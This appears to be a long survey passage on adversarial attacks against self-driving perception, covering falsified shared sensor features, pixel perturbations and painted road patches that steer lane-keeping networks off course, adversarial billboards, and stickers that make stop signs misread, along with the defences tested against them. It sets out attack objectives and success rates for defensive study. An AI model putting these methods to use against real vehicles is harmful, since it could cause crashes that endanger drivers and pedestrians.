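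In closed-loop simulation, this attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. The reverse attack, which makes an approaching car seem to move away, increased the collision risk in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. Both the braking and collision results depend on the receiving car letting its partners' features change the apparent position of an object it can see clearly. A car that gave its own LiDAR priority for such objects would be less exposed, though it would get less help from its partners with objects it sees only partly.

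### New checks and new ways to misuse them

PoseGuard, the defence proposed with PosePert, examines the features around objects that affect the car's next manoeuvre, because a small change stands out more there than in the scene as a whole. It detects 58–84% of the shifts, with a false positive rate of 5%. If that rate applied to each frame, a car processing ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

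Other defences also check features instead of final boxes. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues presented SOMBRA, an attack that hides objects by exploiting the weights a network uses to combine its partners' features. Their defence, LUCIA, lowers the weight of partners whose features differ too much from the rest. PosePert changed LUCIA's trust scores by less than 0.02 on average. *The Latent Guardian* also checks consistency between features, on the grounds that comparing final boxes misses stealthy attacks and raises many false alarms.

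In 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed STTrust as a defence against their own attack. It adds evidence from earlier frames by projecting a partner's previous detections to where they should now be and comparing them with the current ones. Objects that appear suddenly, jump or vanish lower the partner's score, and STTrust keeps a trust record for each identity. It rejected more than 90% of attacks like Pretend Benign and restored precision to nearly its level without an attack.

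An attacker can try to pass this check by giving an invented car a smooth path, as Zhang and colleagues already did in 2023. Trust records also work poorly when vehicles change pseudonyms, because a vehicle with a new pseudonym has no history. A receiver must then either trust unfamiliar vehicles or ignore them.

These defences mostly take the receiver's own view as the reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) instead considers attacks that may also corrupt the receiver's own features, and tries to identify malicious contributions before the features are merged.

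A defence that excludes vehicles can exclude the wrong one. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that uses a physical object to mislead one honest car, while honest cars viewing it from other angles agree about what they see. The defence treats the first car as the source of the disagreement and reduces its influence or excludes it, although no car has sent false data on purpose. Preparing the object requires detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence. ROBOSAC may be less vulnerable because it compares whole scenes, and one disputed object changes that comparison only slightly.

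### How much of the extra view survives

ROBOSAC keeps most of the benefit of sharing, as measured by average precision. Data from all five partners, if honest, would have raised it from 63.5 to 81.3, and the defended receiver reached 77.3, more than three quarters of the possible gain. But the attack in this test was easy to notice, and average precision gives a parked car in plain view the same weight as a cyclist behind a bus.

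The hidden cyclist is a harder case because a car that is alone in detecting a real object looks much like a car that is reporting a fake one. Tu and colleagues tried merging features by their median instead of their mean, which limits the influence of any single car. With four cars, precision under attack rose from 52.3 to 67.7, but without an attack it fell from 89.9 to 87.1. If only one of the four sees the cyclist, the median suppresses its features as outliers. STTrust carries a similar risk because its first check requires a minimum overlap between the objects that the partner and the receiver detect. A partner around the corner would have the most useful view, but it may fail that check because it sees a different street.

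Lin and colleagues use the term "verification asymmetry" for the problem that the most valuable shared information is also what the receiver is least able to check. A second, honest partner can resolve it, but only if that partner can see the same area. If each honest partner had a 30% chance of seeing the hidden spot, independently of the others, at least one of four would see it in 76% of cases. Collaborative perception is therefore easier to defend in dense traffic with many equipped cars than when few cars have the technology.

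A receiver can limit the damage by letting partners add possible objects but never delete objects it has detected itself. Late fusion comes close to this rule, which is why hiding objects in shared lists almost always failed. Partners can still warn the receiver about road users it cannot see, but an invented car could make it brake needlessly, which is dangerous if someone is following closely. The rule does not make it safe to rely on a lack of reports. If a car approaches a blind corner faster because nobody has reported a cyclist there, its safety depends on every vehicle that can see the corner reporting what it detects.

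## Evasion of deterministic camera-based steering

An attacker can mislead a car that steers by camera without joining a network of vehicles, because the car takes its input from the road and its surroundings, where anyone can paint a line or rent a billboard.

### How a frame becomes an angle

A steering network takes a camera frame and outputs a steering angle. Developers usually train it on video from human drivers, using the steering wheel's angle at each moment as the correct answer. NVIDIA's widely copied design passes the frame through convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to find edges and shapes. Further layers combine the results into one number.

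Like other trained networks in service, a steering network is deterministic because its weights are fixed, the software crops and resizes every frame in the same way, and no step is random. Some networks contain dropout layers, which switch off randomly chosen neurons, but these layers normally operate only during training.

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples can also serve as a very simple steering network:

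θ = b + Σ w_i · x_i

Here θ is the angle, x_i is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 255, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels and the average size of the weights is 0.001 degrees per grey level. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 2 levels. Nobody would notice these changes in the image, but they move the angle by 10,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 20 degrees.

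Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the noise typically changes the steering angle by 2 × 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.2 degrees, a hundredth of the attack's effect. The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the camera's resolution.

Real networks behave like this only approximately. Each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so a pixel's effective weight depends on the rest of the image and changes as the attacker alters the image. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

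The example also shows why physical attacks have to be visible. An attacker who controls only 400 of the 10,000 pixels, such as those showing a billboard, would have to shift each by 50 levels to change the steering angle by 20 degrees.

### Attacks on single images

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked two steering networks by altering single camera images. They used 33,608 images from a public challenge by the online school Udacity, each labelled with the human driver's steering angle, and reduced them to 128 by 128 pixels. One network, called Epoch, came from a challenge entry, and the other followed NVIDIA's design. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and could alter the image inside the car.

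In the first experiment, the networks only chose a direction. The team labelled steering angles of more than about 4 degrees as left or right and the rest as straight, which made 70% of the images straight. The Epoch network was 90% accurate and the NVIDIA-style network 86%. For each of 300 images, the team then tried to produce both wrong directions by altering the image. With no limit on how much an image could change, all 600 attempts succeeded.

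The researchers measured each change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.82 was enough to fool the Epoch network every time. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 49,152 colour values, alters each value by slightly less than one grey level.

The NVIDIA-style network required a distance of 121.01, which Chernikova and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. But on the same scale, this distance would shift the average value by more than half its range, yet they report that the altered images looked very similar to the originals, only darker. If the distance was instead measured on colour values from 0 to 255, the change is about half a grey level, and the NVIDIA-style network was no more robust than the other network.

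The second experiment attacked the angle itself. For an image x with correct angle y and a network F, the attacker looks for the change σ that solves:

minimise ‖σ‖₂ − c · (F(x + σ) − y)²

The first term keeps the change small, the second rewards a large error in the steering angle, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The team attacked 100 images on the Epoch network and compared each image's squared error before and after the attack. The error grew by a median factor of 2.4, by a factor of more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by a factor of 69 in the worst case. The L2 distance stayed below 0.57 for 90% of the images.

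These factors correspond to small errors in steering angle. The dataset stores angles divided by 25, so the largest squared error under attack, 0.014, corresponds to about 3 degrees, up from about 1 degree for the worst image without an attack. In the published example, the predicted angle changed from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The network's average squared error in ordinary testing was 0.03, or roughly 4 degrees, so if both figures use the same scale, even the largest error under attack was smaller than the network's ordinary average. A larger c would have produced larger errors but made the changes to the images more visible.

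The attack is also hard to carry out in a moving car. Computing one altered image took about 5 seconds for the Epoch network and 25 seconds for the other. In the threat model, the attacker sends false camera images over the CAN bus from a compromised control unit, but classic CAN frames carry only eight bytes of data each. An attacker with this access could also try to forge the steering command directly.

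### Painted lines and a car that reacts

A wrong steering angle in one frame does little harm if the next frame corrects it. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, observes that perception errors can grow as they pass through planning and control, and that static benchmarks rarely capture this. The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the network's output moves the car and so determines what the camera records next.

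Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, ran such tests in the driving simulator CARLA. They painted one or two black lines on the simulated road, which a human driver would take for skid marks. The main target was a network trained to imitate human drivers. It received the camera frame, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right", and output the steering, throttle and brake.

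The team could not compute a gradient through the simulator, so they had to test each pattern by running a drive of 20 to 40 seconds. Trying every combination of two independent lines on a coarse grid would have taken about 45 days for one scenario. Instead, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next pattern with the highest expected improvement.

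The choice of what to maximise made a large difference. When the search used the sum of the steering angles during the drive, which should be strongly negative for a car that veers left, only 9.5% of the 600 patterns it chose for a right turn caused a collision. When it maximised the absolute difference between the steering angles with and without the pattern, 95.2% did.

The sum fails because the network steers back after the lines have pushed the car to one side, and the two movements cancel out even if the car has already left its lane. The network learned to recover like this from training drives that began at randomly shifted positions.

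Right turns were the easiest to attack. On a straight road, with the better measure, the car entered the opposite lane in 77.3% of runs and collided in 7.5%. On left turns, almost every run ended in the opposite lane, but none ended in a collision. The search selected patterns that were likely to work, so these rates do not give the chance that ordinary skid marks would cause a crash.

To find out why right turns were so vulnerable, the researchers traced the network's strongest internal signals back to the pixels that caused them. Without the added lines, the network followed the double yellow line and steered right (+0.58). With them, it steered left (−0.18), apparently because it processed the lines as a kerb: its internal signals resembled those from a left turn, where a kerb runs across the view.

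Boloor and colleagues also tried to send the car down a different road at a junction without causing an accident. Their highest success rate was 25.9%, for making a car go straight when it should have turned right. They never succeeded in making a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

### Optimising over many expected views

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, optimised a picture for a real billboard. A billboard takes up only a few pixels from a distance and grows as the car approaches, so a picture computed for one frame may have no effect in the next. The team therefore looked for a single picture Δ that causes large errors over a whole drive:

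maximise Σ_i L(f(x_i + p_i(Δ)), A_i)

Here x_i is frame i of a recorded drive, p_i projects the picture into that frame at the right size and angle, and L measures how far the network's output is from the reference angle A_i. Different frames can require opposite changes to the same spot. To reduce these conflicts, the program uses each frame to change only the spots that affect it most, and it usually keeps a change only if the total error increases. It also favours colours that a printer can reproduce.

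This is a special case of expectation over transformation, whose general form is:

maximise over δ: E_t[L(f(t(δ)))]

The attacker chooses a pattern δ, and t is one view the camera might have of it, including distance, angle, blur and light. E_t is the average over all the views the attacker expects. In practice, the attacker draws one or a few views at random, computes the gradient for them, adjusts the pattern and repeats. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any single view than one made for that view alone, but it works in more views.

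The researchers tested printed billboards of about 1.8 by 1.2 metres beside a straight campus road. They computed each picture from recordings of three slow drives, then drove past the finished billboard at 32 km/h. The table gives the average change in steering angle that the optimisation predicted, the change they measured, and the share of frames in which it exceeded 19.8 degrees.

| Light | Intended direction | Predicted change | Measured change | Frames above 19.8° |
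|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

All six billboards moved the steering angle in the intended direction, but in half of the tests the measured change was at most about half the predicted one. The expected views evidently missed some differences between the recorded drives and the tests. A human drove the car and the network only processed the video afterwards, so its errors never affected what the camera recorded.

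The billboards had less effect on a network that contained dropout layers and was trained on images cropped to the road surface. Zhou and colleagues suggest that dropout switches off part of the perturbation, which would make dropout a randomised defence. But dropout is normally inactive once a network is in use, so the cropped images are a more likely explanation. A network trained on the road surface is less likely to react to a billboard.

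### A road patch that accounts for steering

Real lane-keeping systems also limit how fast the steering can move. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for more than 80 car models. Its network finds the lane lines, and a separate controller plans a path between them and computes the steering angle. The network is deterministic but keeps a memory of earlier frames.

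OpenPilot can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees between two frames. At 72 km/h, one successful frame therefore moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm, however large the angle that the controller requests. But the effect accumulates. If every frame adds another 1.25 degrees, each step turns the car further, and the deviation after n frames is approximately:

0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

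That comes to 12 cm after ten frames and 86 cm after twenty, which is one second of driving. An attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row, even as it turns the car and changes what the camera sees. For the billboard results, Zhou and colleagues chose a threshold of 19.8 degrees because they calculated that such an error would carry the car a metre off course in a third of a second. With OpenPilot's limit, the car would deviate by less than 1 cm in that time at 32 km/h.

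Sato and colleagues designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. Their program takes a recorded drive along the target road and adds the patch to the first frame. It computes how the car would respond, then shifts and rotates the next frame to match the car's new position. After simulating the whole drive, it changes the patch to make the detected lane bend more, and repeats the simulation. The patch may contain only shades of grey and must be darker than the real lane lines, which stay visible.

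An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. In 80 scenarios based on real drives, the patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average. The team also compared its method with two simpler ones. The first averaged over random positions and angles of the patch in one camera frame, without simulating the car's motion. The second painted a false lane line, choosing the best of all the lines that fit in the same area.

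| Attack | 12 m long | 18 m long | 24 m long | 36 m long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with simulated motion | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch from one frame over expected views | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Painted lane line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Averaging over expected views is therefore not enough if they are the wrong views. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, though, because averaging over all the frames of a drive, as Zhou and colleagues did, might have come closer. The table also doesn't show how easy painted lines are to put in place. For this reason, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates them as a more serious weakness than the patch, though less effective. In an earlier test by the Chinese company Tencent, a few small stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane.

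The evidence that the patch would work on a real road comes from separate experiments. Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system requested 24.5 degrees of steering, close to the planned 23.4, and at least 20 degrees in each of 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car crashed from all 18 starting positions.

In the test with a real car, the team fed the false lane data directly into OpenPilot's software instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged. The researchers attribute this to the system's cautious settings, but cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so the brakes might have responded to a real vehicle. Although the injected data came from the same recording, small differences in timing and vehicle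 control led to five frontal collisions and five from the side.

### Random changes and input filters

A defender can try to disrupt an attack by changing each frame slightly at random before the network processes it. In the linear example, adding noise of 2 grey levels to the altered image changes the steering angle by about 0.2 degrees, so an attack that shifts the angle by 20 degrees keeps almost all of its effect.

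Shifting the image by a random number of pixels is more disruptive, because a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up with the weights. Suppose a painted spot is equally likely to fall on either of two pixels. If their weights are +0.0010 and +0.0006, brightening the spot still has an average effect of +0.0008 per grey level. If the weights are +0.0010 and −0.0010, the average is zero and the attacker leaves the spot alone. Expectation over transformation does this averaging automatically when t includes the defender's random shifts. The resulting pattern keeps only the broad shapes that still work after a shift.

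A physical attack has usually been selected to survive such changes already, because the car's own motion shifts the view by far more than a few pixels. The road patch still succeeded in at least 95% of cases when the car's position differed by an average of 1 metre from the simulated one. To disrupt such a pattern, the defender would need random changes larger than the variation the attacker has allowed for, and the network would have to operate with those changes all the time.

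Sato and colleagues found this conflict when they tested five input filters against the patch. The filters compressed the image, reduced the number of brightness levels, added random noise, blurred it or rebuilt it with an autoencoder. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the patch still succeeded in 99–100% of cases. Stronger settings reduced its success but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. The team had not designed the patch to beat any of these filters, and an adaptive attacker could include the filter in the simulation and do at least as well.

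### Retraining, maps and consistency checks

Adversarial training is the most obvious alternative, but the team left it for later work. For lane keeping, it would take a lot of computation. Each round of training would need new patches that fool the current version of the network, and each patch requires many simulated drives. The attacker could respond by optimising a different kind of object against the retrained network. In Li and colleagues' tests on shared LiDAR features, training against one gradient attack gave much less protection against another.

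Sato and colleagues discuss comparing the detected lane with the one on a detailed map, a check that in principle avoids the network altogether. They did not test it, and they expect false alarms when the car's estimated position is slightly wrong. On a motorway, a deviation of 0.735 metres takes a car out of its lane, and satellite positioning is usually off by more than that. The patch makes a straight lane appear to bend, so the check could compare the lane's curvature with the map instead, which would depend less on exact position.

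An adaptive attacker could make the bend gentler. Leaving the lane in 2.5 seconds takes a sideways acceleration of only about 0.24 m/s², which at 105 km/h means an almost straight curve with a radius of about 3.6 km. The check would have to detect such a bend within a second or two without reacting to ordinary errors in lane detection. Even a looser check would help, because it would rule out the sharp bends that took the car out of its lane in less than a second and give the driver more time.

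LiDAR can detect lane markings from the way they reflect laser light, so a dark printed pattern would probably affect it differently from a camera. When the team published its work, carmakers seldom fitted LiDAR to ordinary cars because it was expensive. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) proposes a defence that needs no extra sensor. Such attacks typically produce abnormal perception outputs, and the defence uses the uncertainty of those outputs to limit the damage in later stages of the driving system. An adaptive attack would add a term to its objective to keep the network's uncertainty estimate low.

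*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares overlapping images from three cameras, and each set of images with the previous one. It then labels the scene as normal or as one of three known attacks. The researchers acknowledge that stronger, adaptive attacks on detectors exist, but argue that the computation required may make them impractical against real-time systems. That argument doesn't cover an attacker who computes a pattern in advance and prints it, rather than altering every frame as it arrives. A patch on the road also looks consistent across cameras and frames because it is a real object.

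### End-to-end planners in 2026

Recent driving models plan a path several seconds ahead and often combine several cameras with LiDAR. Before presenting their detector, Sahu and colleagues attacked two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop tests in CARLA. The attacker could not query the models and disturbed only the cameras. The first attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, the second added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third inserted faint ghost objects into the image.

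The driving score fell by up to 99%. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so nine such collisions alone would reduce it by 99%. The tests covered only one 1.1 km route, but they are useful evidence against relying on extra sensors alone, because the models failed even though the LiDAR data remained correct. A network that learns to combine sensors may come to depend mainly on one of them, a problem that a separate LiDAR-based check would avoid.

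The newest planners also generate a written explanation of their planned actions. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two of these planners, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, in closed-loop tests. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48% against Alpamayo1.5. Attacks that changed the meaning of the written reasoning succeeded in 48–62% and 40–44% of cases, respectively. The later version was harder to mislead but more vulnerable to attacks that slowed its reasoning.

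Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, explain why a small change in the image can have a large effect on a modern planner. The four planners they studied start from a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths. A learned function scores each path for the current scene, and the planner follows the one with the highest score. This choice is deterministic, whereas generative models often use random numbers.

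In the linear steering example, the angle changes in proportion to the attack. Here, the planner picks the path with the highest score, so an attack must change which path ranks first. If a safe path scores 2.10 and an unsafe one 2.05, narrowing the gap by 0.04 changes nothing, but narrowing it by 0.06 switches the car to the unsafe path. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces that step with an average of all the paths, weighted towards higher scores, and pushes the average towards dangerous driving. The researchers test the resulting attack on the real planner, which still picks the highest-scoring path.

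The attack changed the front camera image by at most 8 grey levels and caused collisions in 26–51% of scenarios, depending on the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for all four planners, so success must include outcomes much milder than a collision. Two of the planners had learned scores for collision risk and for staying on the road, but computed them from the same corrupted image features. None of the planners checked the chosen path afterwards with a geometric rule, which the researchers consider part of the weakness. The benchmark, NAVSIM, rates a planned path against recorded traffic and does not update the camera images to reflect the car's motion, so the results are weaker evidence about a whole drive than those of the closed-loop tests.

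The methods from 2018 to 2020 have carried over better than the numerical results. Bouzidi and colleagues got better results by maximising dangerous behaviour than by maximising the model's training loss, much as Boloor and colleagues' attack depended on choosing the right measure of steering. Bouzidi and colleagues again optimised over random views to design a printed patch for another vehicle. But right turns were vulnerable because one network confused lines with a kerb, and nothing suggests that current planners share this weakness. OpenPilot's steering limit, which made attacks on single frames harmless, may also matter less when one wrong choice sets a path for several seconds, though a planner that chooses again at the next frame can still correct the error. The 2026 results come from simulators and recorded data, and Sato and colleagues' road patch remains closer to a real attack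 than any of them.

An attacker may not need to alter an image to make a planner fail. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed-loop test in which another vehicle follows a physically plausible path chosen to provoke a mistake. A generator turns each traffic situation into realistic camera images, and the planner's response moves the simulated car. An image filter or consistency check would find nothing wrong, because the other vehicle is really there.

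## Altered road signs, from stickers to written commands

Road signs are unguarded, and many already carry stickers or graffiti, so a small alteration attracts little attention. The attacker targets the software that finds a sign in the camera image and identifies its type.

### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attack of this kind. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made two neural networks classify it as a speed limit sign. Both networks were classifiers, which receive a picture already cropped to the sign and assign it to one of the sign types they were trained on. The first, trained on 17 common US signs, was 91% accurate on its test images. The second, trained on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, was 95.7% accurate. The attackers had full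 access to both networks.

The team optimised the pattern over many expected views, as the designers of the adversarial billboard did. Its views included photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels as well as computer-generated variations. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i[L(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*)]

Here x_i is one view of the sign, T_i rotates and scales the pattern to fit that view, and L is the loss for the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants. The mask M limits the change to chosen parts of the sign, λ sets the penalty on the size of the change, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To place the stickers, the team first computed a change that could cover the whole sign, using a penalty that favoured altering a few spots. It then recomputed the pattern for the regions where the changes were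 concentrated.

The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For three of the alterations, they also filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car driving at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images for which the network gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| Alteration of the stop sign | Network | Wanted answer | Fixed positions | Moving car |
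|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 67% | – |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the first network gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%. In another test, the team altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign, and the network read it as a stop sign from 11 of 15 positions, once with a confidence of 13%. A car that ignored low-confidence answers would discard many such readings.

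The team also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the picture the same way in each. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong answer in 70% of cases on the first network and 60% on the second. The networks gave a wrong answer of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A success rate that counts only the intended answer can understate the harm, because a car that reads a stop sign as "yield" is also in danger.

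### The dispute over moving detectors

A car's object detector has to find the sign in an uncropped frame, draw a box around it and identify it, and repeat this for each new frame as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes physical attacks impractical, because a pattern that fools the detector at one distance fails at others.

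Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard gradient methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At the shorter distance, the detector YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by a repeated gradient attack, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance, the rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 28%. They then made larger prints, though still smaller than a real sign, fixed them one at a time to an actual stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, the detector labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would be enough to correct such errors.

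The evidence for that conclusion was thin. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance also did not always help the defender. When the team computed the fast gradient sign attack on a separate sign classifier, the detector found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres. Most importantly, the researchers had computed each pattern for a single image and did not try to keep it working at other distances. They acknowledged this gap by asking whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

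Eykholt and colleagues' stickers worked from various distances, but only against classifiers. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu's group then showed that the leading detectors of the time still recognised the stickered signs. By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had deceived two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Their attacks required large changes, and some of their examples were physical objects. Eykholt's group adapted its stickers to YOLO in the same month.

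A moving camera is therefore no protection by itself, but combining frames offers some. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes an attack harder, although carefully designed examples still fooled the detector.

### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these experiments used research models, whose code and training data are public. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The attack used altered speed limit signs made without access to the system. It succeeded on one system, which does not show how common the weakness is.

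Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from best-selling US brands, without identifying the cars individually. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and computed each on two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both). This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, and the team tried each three times on the roof of a car park.

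Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against stop sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. Eykholt and colleagues' method, with a published transfer rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded, whereas an attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed in every run.

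Three attempts per combination cannot rule out an attack that works only sometimes, since one that succeeds half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The result does show that none of the three attacks is a general method for hiding signs from commercial cars, and that a buyer cannot infer a system's robustness from its popularity.

### How remembering a sign changes the attack

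Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory partly explained the low rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign every time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these systems stored the sign and its location until the car had passed.

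Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose the approach contains m separate moments at which the car could recognise and store the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, but an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once:

hiding: f^m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and five moments, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%. A study that averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

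The full version of the formula uses a different value of f for each stretch of road. For attacks with full knowledge of the model, it reduced the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another method from 87.1% to 45.1%. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The same research group's appearing attack reached 64.2% on models the attacker had no access to, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding, so they did not measure how easily a printed poster could make those cars register a false sign.

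Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the cars. The one car without a lasting memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled had such a memory. The formula also multiplies the probabilities as if each moment were independent, but a sticker that works in one frame will often work in the next. The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is therefore higher than the formula gives.

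The slow test speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because it gave the cars more moments in which to detect it. The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The team drove at 5 mph, or about 2.2 m/s. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, the car has about 22 moments at that speed and fewer than four at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment would then hide the sign throughout about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph.

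A late detection can also be useless. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop. If stickers hide the stop sign until the car is 10 metres away, the system still recognises and stores the sign, but the car crosses the line. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the sign appears on the display before the car passes it. That criterion is reasonable for a system that only informs the driver, but too lenient for one that brakes by itself. Speed limit signs are different because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the tested cars displayed it only after passing the sign.

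### Which defences held in 2025

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared defences on two tasks in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The first was detecting stop signs with a version of YOLO. The second was using OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system that Sato and colleagues attacked with a road patch, to estimate the distance to the car ahead from a camera image.

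Three of the defences filter the image by blurring it, reducing the number of brightness levels, or resizing and padding it at random. A fourth repairs the image with a diffusion model, a network that can turn noise into realistic pictures. The team also retrained the models on a mixture of adversarial examples. The distance columns in the table show the average error under an attack that alters the image of the car ahead. A positive error means the car appears too far away. The last two columns give the share of stop signs the detector found.

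| Defence | Error, car within 20 m | Error, car at 60–80 m | Signs found, fast gradient sign | Signs found, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +29.6 m | +6.8 m | 61% | 84% |
| Blurring | +25.6 m | +2.0 m | 75% | 84% |
| Fewer brightness levels | +28.2 m | +0.6 m | 63% | 84% |
| Random changes | +4.7 m | −21.4 m | 70% | 81% |
| Diffusion repair | +8.4 m | −4.1 m | 94% | 90% |
| Adversarial training on a mixture | +4.9 m | +0.8 m | 95% | 89% |

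Without a defence, a car less than 20 metres away appeared about 30 metres farther away than it was, which could prevent braking. Random changes removed most of this error but made distant cars appear 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The three filters did nothing against the stickers. Filters can smooth away faint disturbances, but the stickers consist of large, high-contrast shapes designed to survive changes in the image.

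Diffusion repair worked well on signs but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 to 40 metres. The filters took about 20 milliseconds. Adversarial training adds no delay in use, and Chen and colleagues consider it the most practical of the defences they tested. It also had the worst single failure, in which the retrained model underestimated the distance to cars 60–80 metres away by an average of 43 metres when the attack was only random noise.

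Retraining a detector only on sticker examples reduced the share of stop signs it found in images with random noise from 63% to 54.5%. Another method, contrastive learning, trains the network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same image. Chen and colleagues describe its performance against the fast gradient sign method as strong, but in their results the detector found only 52–59% of the signs with it, fewer than the undefended detector found.

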